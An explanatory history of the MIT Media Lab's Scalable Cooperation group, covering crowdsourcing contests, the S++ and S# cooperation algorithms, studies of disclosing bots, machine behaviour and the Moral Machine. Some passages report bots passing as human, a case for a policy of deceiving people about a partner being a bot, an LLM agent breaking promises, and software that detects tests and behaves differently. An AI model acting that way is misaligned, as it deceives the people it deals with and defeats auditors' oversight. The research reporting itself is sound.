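# The Scalable Cooperation group at the MIT Media Lab, 2015 to 2020

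## Where did the group come from, and what was it for?

Scalable Cooperation was a research group at the MIT Media Lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan led from 2015. Its members first studied how large numbers of people work together over the Internet, and later how people and machines cooperate. Outside the university it became known for the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Rahwan left for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin in 2019, and the group wound down by 2020.

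The Media Lab belongs to MIT's School of Architecture and Planning and dates from 1985. In the academic year 2015–16 it had 24 research groups, 26 faculty members and principal investigators, and 164 graduate students, according to MIT Media Lab's *Quick Facts*. Their projects ranged from treatments for neurological disorders to a stackable electric car. A Media Lab group consists of a professor, who sets its subject, and the students, postdoctoral researchers and research scientists who work with that professor. For Scalable Cooperation, MIT Media Lab's *group members* also lists an administrative assistant and a research affiliate.

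Companies pay for a good part of the Lab's work. In the financial year 2017, $30 million of the Lab's budget of about $73 million came from its consortium members, $17 million from gifts and $13 million from sponsored projects (MIT, 2017). Membership gives a company access to all of the Lab's research, not just one group's (MIT Media Lab, *Levels of Sponsorship*). Members also receive royalty-free licences to any patents the Lab registers while they belong (MIT Media Lab, *A Unique Perspective*, 2016).

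### Rahwan before MIT

Rahwan, who is from Aleppo in Syria, earned a doctorate in information systems, with a focus on artificial intelligence, at the University of Melbourne in 2005. He then taught at the British University in Dubai and moved to the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi, where he rose from assistant to associate professor, according to the short CV in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Iyad Rahwan*. Masdar was a young graduate university for energy and sustainable technology, which the government of Abu Dhabi had founded in collaboration with MIT. By 2010 he was listing both Masdar and MIT as affiliations on his papers and writing with the MIT computer scientist Alex Pentland. At Masdar he ran a laboratory for social computing and artificial intelligence.

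Much of his work there concerned crowdsourcing, getting a task done through an open call to many people, usually online. The Network Challenge, which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced in October 2009, set the direction. DARPA would put up ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places across the continental United States and pay $40,000 to the first team to report all ten positions. A senior analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency thought the problem could not be solved by conventional means. Some 4,000 teams entered, though DARPA counted no more than 100 as serious. A team from MIT found every balloon in 8 hours and 52 minutes, with the help of almost 4,400 people it had recruited in the previous 36 hours or so.

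*Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) described how the team had done it. The team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. Whoever found the balloon would get $2,000, the person who had recruited the finder would get $1,000, that person's recruiter would get $500, and so on, halving at each step to the top of the chain. The payments for a balloon would always total less than $4,000, so the team could promise them without knowing how long any chain would grow.

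Suppose Anna signs up on the team's website and recruits Ben and Carla. Ben recruits Dan, who finds a balloon. Dan gets $2,000, Ben $1,000 and Anna $500. Carla recruits Ed, and Ed recruits Fay, who finds another balloon. Fay gets $2,000, Ed $1,000, Carla $500 and Anna $250. Anna makes $750 in total without having to look for a balloon.

Anna is paid because a finder's fee alone would give people a reason not to tell their friends, who would become rivals. Someone with a small chance *p* of spotting a particular balloon expects *p* × $2,000 from searching alone. Each friend they recruit with the same chance adds *p* × $1,000, and each person that friend recruits adds *p* × $500. Ten recruits therefore raise the expected reward sixfold, even if none of them recruits anyone else.

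That calculation assumes that newcomers search new places. If they all search the same places, each new recruit lowers everyone else's chance of being first, and the reason to recruit is less obvious. Pickard and colleagues proved that recruiting all one's friends is still a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone, as long as no single person can keep half the population from hearing about the hunt. People also lose nothing by signing up through a friend's link, because the finder gets $2,000 however many recruiters are above them in the chain.

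A finder could exploit the scheme by inventing a person, "recruiting" that person and reporting the balloon under the false name, which would raise the finder's total from $2,000 to $3,000, or to $3,500 with two false names. Pickard and colleagues saw no successful case of this in their data and suspected that the hunt had ended before people noticed the opportunity.

The team won, but it is less clear how well the scheme worked. Excluding people who joined on their own and recruited nobody, each participant brought in 0.93 others on average, compared with 0.26 in an earlier experiment with newsletter subscriptions. The largest recruitment tree held 602 people, and the deepest had 14 levels. But when the average is below one, each generation of recruits is smaller than the last and recruitment eventually stops. The team's recruits came in 845 separate trees. The team also had no comparison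 group working for a flat prize, so MIT's name and the publicity around the contest may explain some of the higher recruitment rate.

### The Tag Challenge and the limits of crowds

Rahwan got to try the idea himself in 2012. In the Tag Challenge, sponsored by the US State Department, teams had to find and photograph five "thieves", played by actors, in Stockholm, London, Bratislava, New York and Washington. On 31 March, the organisers released a mug shot at eight in the morning local time in each city, and the actors then followed set routes in public for twelve hours. Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who had been in the MIT balloon team, led a team from Masdar. Like the balloon team, they rewarded people for recruiting others as well as for finding the targets. They located three of the five thieves and won, although no team member lived in any of the cities.

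This time the searchers knew which cities mattered, so participants could contact people there instead of telling everybody. In *Targeted social mobilization in a global manhunt*, Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2013) examined whether people would do this under time pressure. They collected Twitter messages about the contest and separated those that named a particular user from those that went out to all followers. As the day approached, the share that named someone rose to about 70%, and about 65% of the people named were in a target city. Multiplying these shares gives about 46% of messages directed at someone in a target city.

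Large cities attract messages even when nobody targets them, so the team built a baseline model in which messages wander at random between the world's cities. It used flight frequencies as a proxy for how much the inhabitants of two cities communicate. Only about 5% of the simulated messages ended up in the five target cities. To come near the observed 46%, the model's senders had to pick the contact closest to a target at least 30% of the time, so the team estimated that about one message in three was deliberately targeted. The estimate relies on air traffic as a proxy for friendship and on data from a single contest. Still, the gap between 5% and 46% is probably too wide for the choice of proxy alone to explain.

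A companion study by Rutherford, Rahwan, Cebrian and others was less encouraging. They simulated the balloon hunt, and the Masdar Institute announced the results in April 2013 in a press release, Zawya's *'Proceedings of the National Academy of Science' Publishes Paper* (2013). Social media alone could repeat the feat with a 90% chance of success, but only if every condition was close to ideal. The search needed very well-connected people who responded fast and had friends far away, and many "passive recruits", who don't spread the word but will report a balloon if they walk past one. Rahwan placed the task "at the limit of human capability", and Cebrian said "we cannot find 20 balloons in nine hours".

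Some people tried to make these crowdsourcing efforts fail. During the balloon hunt, the MIT team received false sightings, which it filtered out by inspecting photographs and checking whether a report's IP address matched the place it described. In DARPA's Shredder Challenge of 2011, a contest to piece together shredded documents, a team led by a veteran of the balloon hunt did better than any other crowdsourcing entry until a series of coordinated attacks undid its volunteers' work, and it never finished the puzzle. During the Tag Challenge, opponents sabotaged the Masdar team's platform and impersonated the team on social media. In *Impossible by Conventional Means*, Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2020) reviewed ten such contests and concluded that misinformation and sabotage are a regular feature of open calls. They still wanted more contests, arguing that a public challenge reveals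 such side effects early.

The same retrospective also listed political division as an obstacle. Rutherford and colleagues simulated a recruitment drive across the fifty US states, using data on Facebook friendships between counties and the 2016 election results. They varied how often people refused a recruiter from the other party, and the drive succeeded less often as refusals increased. Wyoming was the hardest state to reach for a campaign that began among Democrats in Massachusetts.

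### Social dilemmas

The hoarded tip and the sabotaged puzzle both reflect a conflict between what benefits one participant and what benefits all of them. In its pure form, this conflict is a social dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. Pollution is the usual example. Suppose two towns share a lake, and a filter costs the town that installs it $3 million but yields cleaner water worth $2 million to each town. The table gives the net result in millions of dollars, with town A first and town B second.

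| | B installs a filter | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A installs a filter** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A is $1 million better off not installing, whatever B does. It gets $2 million instead of $1 million if B installs, and breaks even instead of losing $1 million if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so neither installs and both end with nothing, when they could have had $1 million each. With a million households instead of two towns, the temptation grows, because each household bears the whole burden of its own restraint and receives a tiny share of the benefit.

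One solution is to change the payoffs, as the balloon scheme did for the narrower problem of getting people to share news. Another early project of Rahwan's group applied the same idea to pollution. It sought to shift the consequences of a person's conduct from society at large to that person's friends and acquaintances, who would then have a reason to pressure that person. Cooperation among millions would then resemble cooperation within a small circle, which people manage better.

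### The founding and the two mission statements

Rahwan set up Scalable Cooperation at the Media Lab in 2015. That September, he advertised two postdoctoral positions in his own group and that of his colleague Cesar Hidalgo (*Associate Professor, Media Lab, MIT*). In February 2016 he advertised four more as part of a new initiative on data science, AI and society.

The group's first known motto was "Reimagining the way society organizes, cooperates, and governs itself". Beneath it, MIT Media Lab's *Scalable Cooperation* described tribes, clubs, technocracies and democracies as inventions that let people coordinate in larger numbers than before. Instant communication, online networks, algorithms and crowdsourcing might improve such institutions or allow people to replace them. The group therefore aimed to understand how technology is changing human cooperation and to design "radically new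 ways of scaling up cooperation". These aims combined social science with engineering, as Rahwan had done earlier in his career by building schemes, running them on real people and studying the data.

The methods followed suit. In a version of the statement for prospective students, also under the title MIT Media Lab's *Scalable Cooperation*, the group named five:

- building and running large systems for new forms of cooperation, with techniques from crowdsourcing and machine learning;
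- analysing big data sets from news, social media, sensors, phones and its own systems;
- running behavioural experiments, online or in the laboratory;
- modelling social phenomena with mathematics, statistics and simulation;
- developing AI systems "capable of ethical decision-making".

The last item doesn't fit well with a mission statement about how people govern themselves, and the project list was similarly mixed. Of the eight projects listed under the first motto, four dealt with crowds and online networks, including the Tag Challenge and the Shredder Challenge, and a fifth was the work on peer pressure. The other three were about machines, although the motto did not yet mention artificial intelligence. One was on algorithms that cooperate with people, and two were on the ethics of driverless cars, a subject Rahwan had taken up by November 2015.

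Artificial intelligence was added to the motto later. MIT Media Lab's *Reimagining human cooperation in the age of social media and artificial intelligence* uses the new wording as its title, and its text no longer includes the two numbered aims. Social media is now a means of tackling problems "of planetary scale in a time-critical fashion", and advances in AI and computer optimisation are meant to help people rethink how they solve problems. The quoted phrase could almost describe the balloon hunt.

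The new motto is undated, but the group adopted it after June 2016, since the list of projects under the old motto already included the Moral Machine, which went online that month. The Media Lab launched a new website within the following year, and the group may well have rewritten its motto then, though nothing confirms it. By July 2018 the group was describing itself differently. In an advertisement for a laboratory coordinator, which the International Society for Presence Research's *Job* (2018) reproduced, it asked how society can anticipate and respond to "major disruptions" from AI, the Web and social media in the way people work, learn, cooperate and govern. Three years earlier it had treated those technologies mainly as material for new institutions. The coordinator would help run online studies, and the group would consider a background in moral philosophy as well as one in programming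 or statistics.

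## What did the group find out about cooperation between people and machines?

When Rahwan's group began work, the best-known successes of artificial intelligence were victories over people at chess and on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The MIT Media Lab, describing one of the group's first projects, complained that researchers had paid less attention to machines that learn to cooperate with humans.

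*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) presented an algorithm that cooperated with people about as well as people cooperated with each other. Rahwan worked on it with Jacob Crandall, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University in Utah, and seven others. Cooperation is a different problem from winning at chess, where a program can treat whatever is good for its opponent as bad for itself. A program that shares a resource with someone has to persuade a wary partner to cooperate without letting that partner exploit it. It also has to learn how within a few rounds, because people won't play thousands.

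They studied repeated games, in which the same players play many times and can respond to each other's earlier choices. The two towns on the lake face a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma for two players, and repetition changes their problem. If the filters need replacing every year, town A can keep paying as long as town B does and stop when B stops, which gives B a reason to keep paying.

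### Choosing a strategy

Crandall and colleagues first had 25 existing algorithms play one another in 144 types of game. These are all the types possible when two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes without ties. The team ran matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds and ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average payoff and worst result.

An algorithm called S++, which Crandall had published in 2014, came first or second on every measure at every length. Generous tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move but sometimes forgives a betrayal, does well in the prisoner's dilemma but ranked only about 15th on average across all the games. Algorithms that use regret minimisation, the central technique of champion poker programs, also did poorly. This supports the group's complaint, since a method that wins at poker evidently need not be good at cooperating.

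S++ contains 13 simpler strategies, called experts, and repeatedly chooses which one to follow. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players might each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. From these payoffs S++ calculates a range of possible compromises. Both players could always cooperate, for 3 each. They could take turns exploiting each other, for an average of 2.5 each. Or they could alternate between cooperating and letting one player exploit the other, for an average of 4 for the exploiter and 1.5 for the other player.

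Ten of the experts come from five such compromises, two for each. One plays its own part in the compromise, and the other also punishes a partner who departs from it until the partner no longer gains by doing so. Of the other three experts, one secures the best payoff a player can guarantee alone, and another learns the best response to the partner's habits.

The choice among experts depends on an aspiration level α, the average payoff per round that S++ treats as achievable. S++ also calculates the potential of each expert, meaning the highest payoff that expert could be expected to bring. It sets aside every expert whose potential is below α, picks one of the rest and follows it for *m* rounds. If *R* is the average payoff in those rounds, S++ then updates its aspiration level:

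new α = λ<sup>m</sup> × old α + (1 − λ<sup>m</sup>) × *R*

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how slowly the level changes. Suppose α starts at 3, λ<sup>m</sup> is 0.9, and the partner keeps defecting, so that *R* is 1. The new level is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. After two more periods like this, it drops to about 2.46, and taking turns for 2.5 each becomes acceptable. S++ keeps its current strategy as long as payoffs meet the aspiration level, so it rarely abandons cooperation that works.

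S++ quickly learned to cooperate with copies of itself but did much worse with people. In four repeated games, a person and S++ reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds, though people didn't cooperate consistently with each other either.

### Adding cheap talk

The players in these games couldn't talk to each other, as people usually can. Earlier experiments had found that people cooperate more when they can exchange cheap talk, meaning messages that don't bind the players or directly affect their payoffs. Most learning algorithms' plans can't be put into intelligible messages, because their internal workings don't correspond to ideas that people use. Each expert in S++, however, embodies some notion of a fair deal, punishment or forgiveness, so Crandall and colleagues could attach suitable messages to it. They called the resulting algorithm S# (pronounced "S sharp").

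At the start of each round, both players chose messages from a fixed list, which had 19 entries according to the 2017 preprint of *Cooperating with Machines*. Neither saw the other's messages before sending their own. If a partner's proposal might meet S#'s aspiration level, S# considered only the experts whose plans fitted that proposal. To limit the risk of deception, it disregarded proposals more often when the partner had failed to keep earlier ones. It also stopped sending messages to a partner who repeatedly ignored its proposals.

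Here is how five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma might go if S# stays with the expert that offers mutual cooperation and punishes betrayal.

| Round | Person | S# | Person's points | S#'s points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | defects | defects | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 |

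Before round 1, S# proposes that both cooperate and threatens punishment otherwise. When the person cooperates, it might reply "Sweet. We are getting rich!", one of the phrases that Neuroscience News reported. When the person betrays it in round 2, it might reply "Curse you!" and "You will pay for that!". The person collects 6 points in rounds 2 and 3, the same as cooperation would have brought, so S# continues the punishment. After round 4, the person has 7 points since the betrayal began, instead of 9. S# then sends a message of forgiveness and renews its offer. The person earns 13 points over the five rounds, and would have earned 15 by cooperating throughout.

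### How well S# did with people

In three studies, 220 people played 472 games. The last study had 66 volunteers, who played against each other or against S# without knowing which. Besides the prisoner's dilemma they played Chicken, in which each player gains most by standing firm while the other gives way, and the Alternator Game, in which the best fair arrangement is to take turns. In a version used by Oudah, Rahwan and colleagues (2018), in *How AI Wins Friends and Influences People in Repeated Games*, players who alternate get 100 and 40 points in turn, or 70 on average. (That Rahwan is Talal Rahwan of Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, not Iyad.)

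Pairs of people did not often cooperate when they couldn't exchange messages, and neither did pairs made up of a person and the algorithm S#. Both kinds of pair cooperated twice as much when they could exchange messages. Two copies of S# cooperated as much without messages as the other pairs did with them. When the copies could also exchange messages, they cooperated far more consistently than any pair that included a person.

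Crandall and colleagues traced the difference to two human habits. Many people stopped cooperating after cooperation was established, which almost always left them worse off. A sizable share also did not do what they had said they would, whereas S# typically carried out the plans it proposed. The team estimated that if people had kept cooperating and kept their word, but otherwise played the same way, pairs of them would have done nearly as well as two copies of S#.

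The participants judged S# to be human about as often as they did real people. S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise. But a list of stock phrases makes a person easy to imitate. The list also kept people from negotiating in their own words, so the study doesn't show how S# would have compared with people who could talk freely. The sample was small too, with 36 pairings of each kind that included a person.

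S#'s insults were probably not the reason for its success. Oudah and colleagues gave S# and a more lenient algorithm several manners of speaking and tested them on people, starting with 96 volunteers at the Masdar Institute. One manner followed the advice in Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, another belittled the partner, and a third stuck to facts. An algorithm that learned quickly, explained what it was doing and followed Carnegie's advice did best both at getting people to cooperate and at making them want to play with it again.

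Crandall and colleagues also tried a game with several moves per round. In the Block Game, two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three, and a valid set scores the sum of the numbers on its blocks. One fair split gives both players 18 points. Another gives one player 40 and the other 10, so players who take turns getting the better set average 25. Such a plan is awkward to spell out move by move, so the program sent general messages such as "Let's cooperate" and left the partner to work out the details. An early version earned substantially more with human partners when it could send messages, even though it did not respond to theirs. However, the team tested S# with people in only five games, all with two players who could see all the payoffs.

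### Telling people that their partner is a bot

The volunteers in these studies didn't know whether they were playing with a machine. Outside the laboratory, keeping people unaware of this was becoming controversial. Google had demonstrated Duplex, a voice assistant that booked tables by telephone and imitated human hesitations, and critics called it deceitful. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, published in November 2019 by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon, Crandall, Rahwan and colleagues, reported what happened when players did know.

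The team recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. About half played with another person and half with S++, the version without messages. In each half, the team told some participants the truth about what their partner was and misled others. This let them separate the effect of what the partner was from the effect of what participants believed it was.

People cooperated in 46% of their decisions when the partner was really a bot and in 41% when it was a person. The gap grew during the game because cooperation between people declined while cooperation with the bot held steady. But people who believed they were playing with a bot cooperated less, whether or not the belief was true. Labeling the partner a bot made no significant difference in the first round, but it did by the second, even among people whose partner had just cooperated.

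Telling people that their partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points. The bot did better than a real person when people took it for human, but worse when they knew it was a bot, until cooperation between human pairs declined to the same level late in the game. The way S++ learns may have added to the drop. Its aspiration level fell further when people knew it was a bot, and the lower that level falls, the less likely S++ is to attempt mutual cooperation. The team also told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human, but these participants behaved much like those who had not received the advice.

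Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues concluded that society may have to choose between honest bots and effective ones. People can't decide case by case, because a bot that asked permission to pass as human would reveal that it was a machine. They would have to agree in advance to a general policy of deception. The team compared this with orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen to keep prejudice from affecting the choice. But a screen makes auditions both fairer and more efficient, whereas Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues acknowledged that hiding a bot's identity may conflict with respect and dignity. The data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hoped for "a right to know in most situations".

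The choice may be less stark than it looked, because the bot in this experiment could not talk, and talking had doubled cooperation in the earlier one. Both studies predate large language models that can hold an open conversation. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested such models with 1,152 participants in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. Talal Rahwan, who had worked on the transparency study, was a co-author. In each of ten rounds, two players exchanged messages in their own words and then played a prisoner's dilemma. In the main experiment, participants knew whether their partner was a machine.

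The team gave the models three characters. A cooperative agent aimed to help its partner, a selfish one pursued its own payoff, and a fair one balanced its own interest against the common interest, giving its own slightly more weight. People cooperated with the fair agent about as often as with other people, and significantly less with the other two. Cooperation with the cooperative agent was apparently lower because some people repaid its help while others took advantage of it. Unlike S#, the fair agent sometimes broke its promises, but participants rated it as more trustworthy than human partners.

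Disclosure therefore doesn't always reduce a partner's cooperation with a machine. But the experiment doesn't show how language models do in repeated games. Participants met a new partner in every round, so they couldn't punish a partner later for a broken promise or build the kind of lasting cooperation at which S++ did better than people.

### Machine behaviour

In these experiments, the researchers studied an algorithm much as a psychologist studies a participant, by putting it in a situation and recording what it did. Rahwan came to think that this approach needed a name. He later told Quanta Magazine, in *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, that he and Manuel Cebrian discussed how to describe their research in Harvard Yard in October 2017. He thought of his friend Iain Couzin, who studies animal behaviour, and wondered why only computer scientists were studying algorithms.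 Rahwan and Cebrian settled on "machine behaviour", the study of what AI systems do in their environment, using the methods of the behavioural sciences.

In *Machine Behaviour*, published in *Nature* in April 2019, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues called for a broad research agenda under that name. Couzin was among the 23 authors, along with economists, psychologists and computer scientists. MIT Media Lab's *Machine Behavior* (2019) lists five people from the Lab on the project, including Pentland and the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal.

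The proposal drew on the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who asked four questions about animal behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what function it serves and how it evolved. S++ can illustrate all four:

- Its mechanism is the set of experts and the aspiration level that selects among them.
- Its development is the way the aspiration level changes during a game, falling further with people than with copies of itself.
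- Its function is to earn high payoffs with many kinds of partner. In one of Crandall's simulations, successful algorithms spread through a population over 10,000 generations, and S++ ranked first at all three game lengths.
- Its evolution runs through an older algorithm called S, to which Crandall added the rule for setting aside unpromising experts, and on to S#, which added messages. Some of its experts also reproduce older strategies, such as generous tit-for-tat.

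An engineer could describe the program's mechanism from its code, but not how it develops with people, because that depends on how they treat it. Rahwan made a similar point about driverless cars to Quanta Magazine. He imagined that such cars had eliminated 90% of fatal accidents, but that one manufacturer's cars killed far fewer passengers than the others and twice as many pedestrians. Each car might pass its technical tests, and people would notice the pattern only by comparing what the cars do on the road, which an economist could do without knowing how they work.

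Researchers need access to the algorithms to make such comparisons. The group tried to help with TuringBox, a platform that MIT Media Lab described as making it easier for social and behavioural scientists to study AI. MIT Media Lab's *TuringBox* lists nine people who worked on the platform, six of them research assistants. The Lab now lists the project as archived.

Rahwan told Quanta Magazine that Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, objected to the word "behaviour" because she thought ascribing agency to machines takes responsibility away from the people behind them, who may be the ones misbehaving. He replied that behaviour does not imply free will or great intelligence, since scientists also study the behaviour of ants and single-celled organisms. In his view, what matters is how a thing acts in the world and what influences it.

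This reply answers a worry about free will better than it answers Bryson's worry about responsibility. In the same interview, Rahwan said that machines increasingly "have agency" and called them actors, the sort of language she was warning against. His example of the cars is a better defence, because a finding that one company's cars kill twice as many pedestrians would make it easier to hold that company to account, whatever researchers call the cars' behaviour.

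Experiments on people and machines have since become common. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (2023), published in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, counted more than 160 studies, from various disciplines, of how people cooperate with machines, though it doesn't attribute the growth to Rahwan's group. The studies differed drastically in what they told participants about who received the machine's earnings. In an experiment with 1,198 people, participants were considerably more generous and more inclined to return favours when they knew a human would get the money than when they knew nobody would. How much worse S++ did when people knew it was a bot may therefore depend partly on who they thought would get its earnings.

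## How did the Moral Machine become the group's best-known work, and what did critics say?

The Moral Machine started as a companion to a paper in *Science* about whom a driverless car should protect when it can't save everyone. Rahwan wrote the paper, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), with Jean-François Bonnefon of the Toulouse School of Economics and Azim Shariff, a psychologist then at the University of Oregon. It reported six online surveys of about 1,900 US residents in total. The researchers recruited the participants in 2015 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

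In the first survey, a car could kill either ten pedestrians or its own passenger, and 76% of participants thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. When asked to rate the most moral way to program such cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), they gave a median answer of 85. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, only 23% of participants wanted the car to kill its passenger to save a single pedestrian. Even when people imagined a relative in the car with them, their average rating of the sacrifice was above the midpoint of the scale.

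They were much less keen to buy such a car. Their median likelihood of buying was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them and their relative. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in the participant's own car.

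This is a social dilemma like the one with the two towns and their filters. Everyone would be safer if all cars minimised casualties, but each person is safest in a car that puts its passengers first. Governments often solve such problems by making everyone cooperate, as when they require vaccinations before children start school. Participants disliked that solution for driverless cars. Their median likelihood of buying one was 59 without a law that made cars minimise casualties and 21 with one.

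Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warned that such a law might cause more deaths than it prevented. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and switching to driverless cars that protect their passengers would reduce them to 100. Making the cars minimise casualties instead would save another 10 lives a year. If the law delayed the switch by one year, 900 more people would die, and it would take 90 years for the law to save that many.

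The purchase figures are weak evidence of what people would buy, because participants couldn't buy a fully driverless car at the time and had just imagined one killing them. The team noted that the gap reflected public feeling about a very new issue and might not last.

### From a bakery to 40 million decisions

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan conceived the Moral Machine about six months before the paper came out, while discussing a follow-up study. Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza, two members of Rahwan's group, built the website and collected the data. They recalled in *Inside the Moral Machine* that they spent a month trying out designs and settled on one modelled on personality quizzes. After 13 dilemmas, visitors learned which characters they had spared and sacrificed most often and how their priorities compared with everyone else's. They could share the results with friends.

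The site went online on 23 June 2016, the day the paper appeared, and crashed thirty minutes later. Awad and Dsouza were flying to a conference in Chicago that day and couldn't fix it until they landed. They started repairs in the taxi from the airport, using a mobile hotspot, and continued in the hotel lobby and through most of the next day.

Press coverage of the *Science* paper brought the Moral Machine its first visitors, and the quiz format helped bring many more. In October 2016, the site reached the front page of Reddit twice. Popular YouTubers filmed themselves struggling with the dilemmas, and translations into nine more languages helped the site spread to Japanese Twitter and the Russian network VK. By July 2017, the site had collected more than 30 million decisions.

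*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), published in *Nature*, analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. By then the team included Joseph Henrich and Jonathan Schulz of Harvard, who study how morality differs between cultures, and Richard Kim of Rahwan's group, who helped analyse the data by country.

### How the experiment worked

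Every dilemma showed a driverless car whose brakes had failed. It could stay on course and kill one group of characters, or swerve and kill another. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 possible characters, including a baby, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

The team studied nine features of the dilemmas. Six concerned the characters: human or pet, more or fewer, younger or older, higher or lower in social status, fit or large, and female or male. Each visitor got two dilemmas about each of these six, plus one entirely random dilemma. The other three features varied at random in every dilemma: which group would live if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. About 26 million different dilemmas were possible, not counting the entirely random ones.

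In one Moral Machine scenario, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. Swerving kills the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Someone who saves the passengers may be favoring younger people, people who obey the law or people in the car. Researchers can't tell which from a single answer, but they can from a large number of answers if these features vary independently.

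Suppose 400 visitors each judge one dilemma between a younger and an older group. The invented numbers below reproduce two of the published results.

| | Visitors who spared the younger group | Visitors who spared the older group |
|---|---|---|
| **Younger group lives if the car stays on course** | 155 | 45 |
| **Younger group lives if the car swerves** | 143 | 57 |

Visitors spared the younger group 298 times out of 400, or 74.5% of the time, and the older group 25.5% of the time, so the effect of age is 49 percentage points. People's reluctance to make the car swerve doesn't distort this figure, because each age group benefits from it equally often. Visitors kept the car on course 155 + 57 = 212 times, or 53% of the time, and made it swerve 47% of the time, so the effect of that reluctance is 6 percentage points.

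The team called this quantity the average marginal component effect. In general, it is the difference one feature makes to a group's chance of survival, averaged over all combinations of the other features. But some combinations make no sense. Passengers can't cross the road illegally, for example, so the team compared passengers with pedestrians only in scenes without traffic signals.

### What visitors chose

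Visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the younger over the older (by the 49 points in the example). They also favoured, in descending order of strength, pedestrians who crossed legally, people of higher status, the fit, women, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course. Visitors were 15 points more likely to spare a lone girl than a lone adult, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

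The sizes of these effects depend partly on the design. The published analysis of age used only dilemmas that set younger characters against older ones. When both groups are the same age, age has no effect and each group survives half the time on average. In a supplement, Awad and colleagues estimated that giving equal weight to dilemmas with matched groups would halve the effects of age, species, gender, fitness and status. The preference for the young would fall from 49 points to about 25, while the preference for saving more lives would stay the same. The 49-point figure therefore describes how people choose when the groups differ in age, and can't by itself show how much age matters in crashes generally.

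To compare countries, the team took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and grouped them by the similarity of their nine effects. Three clusters emerged:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for the young was much weaker than elsewhere, as was its preference for people of higher status.
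- The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. It favoured the young, women, the fit and people of higher status more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly.

Most countries had the same preference on each feature but differed in how strong it was. Some of these differences matched what other research had found about the countries. Visitors from places with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those from places with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. Visitors from countries culturally closer to the United States also tended to answer more like American visitors, with a correlation of 0.49.

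The team took these patterns as a sign that the data were reliable, even though visitors chose whether to take part. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and women made up only 27% of those who gave their details. When the team reweighted the American answers to match the US population by gender, age, income and education, the effects kept their order and direction, except for the slight preference between passengers and pedestrians. But reweighting can't correct for other traits that make people more likely to take an online quiz about car crashes. Visitors from different countries may also be more alike than their countries' populations are, so the real differences between countries could be larger.

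### Society in the loop

Rahwan explained the purpose of such data in an essay he first published on Medium in August 2016, seven weeks after the launch. The journal version, *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017), starts from an established engineering idea, the "human in the loop", a person who supervises an automated system and corrects its mistakes, as a pilot does with an autopilot. This works when everyone agrees on the goal, such as landing the plane safely.

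People disagree about how a system that controls millions of cars should divide risk between passengers and pedestrians. Rahwan thought that society, rather than a single supervisor, should decide which values the system serves and who bears the burdens. He compared this to a social contract, in which citizens accept a government's power in return for protection and a say in how it rules. He used the phrase "society in the loop" for letting the public's values shape and check automated systems.

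In this process, people express their values, those with conflicting interests negotiate trade-offs, and someone checks whether the machines comply. The Moral Machine helps only with the first step. To check compliance, Rahwan suggested auditors who would test algorithms from the outside, for instance by running a car's software through simulated traffic to see whether it puts cyclists at undue risk. He added that the auditors would also have to watch cars on real roads, because software might detect a test and behave differently, as Volkswagen's had done in emissions tests.

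Rahwan also considered an objection from the journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued in the 1920s that the public can't know enough to decide questions of policy. Rahwan accepted much of this but replied that experts can't dictate a society's values, and that those values should be the standard for judging both experts and algorithms.

### What the team recommended

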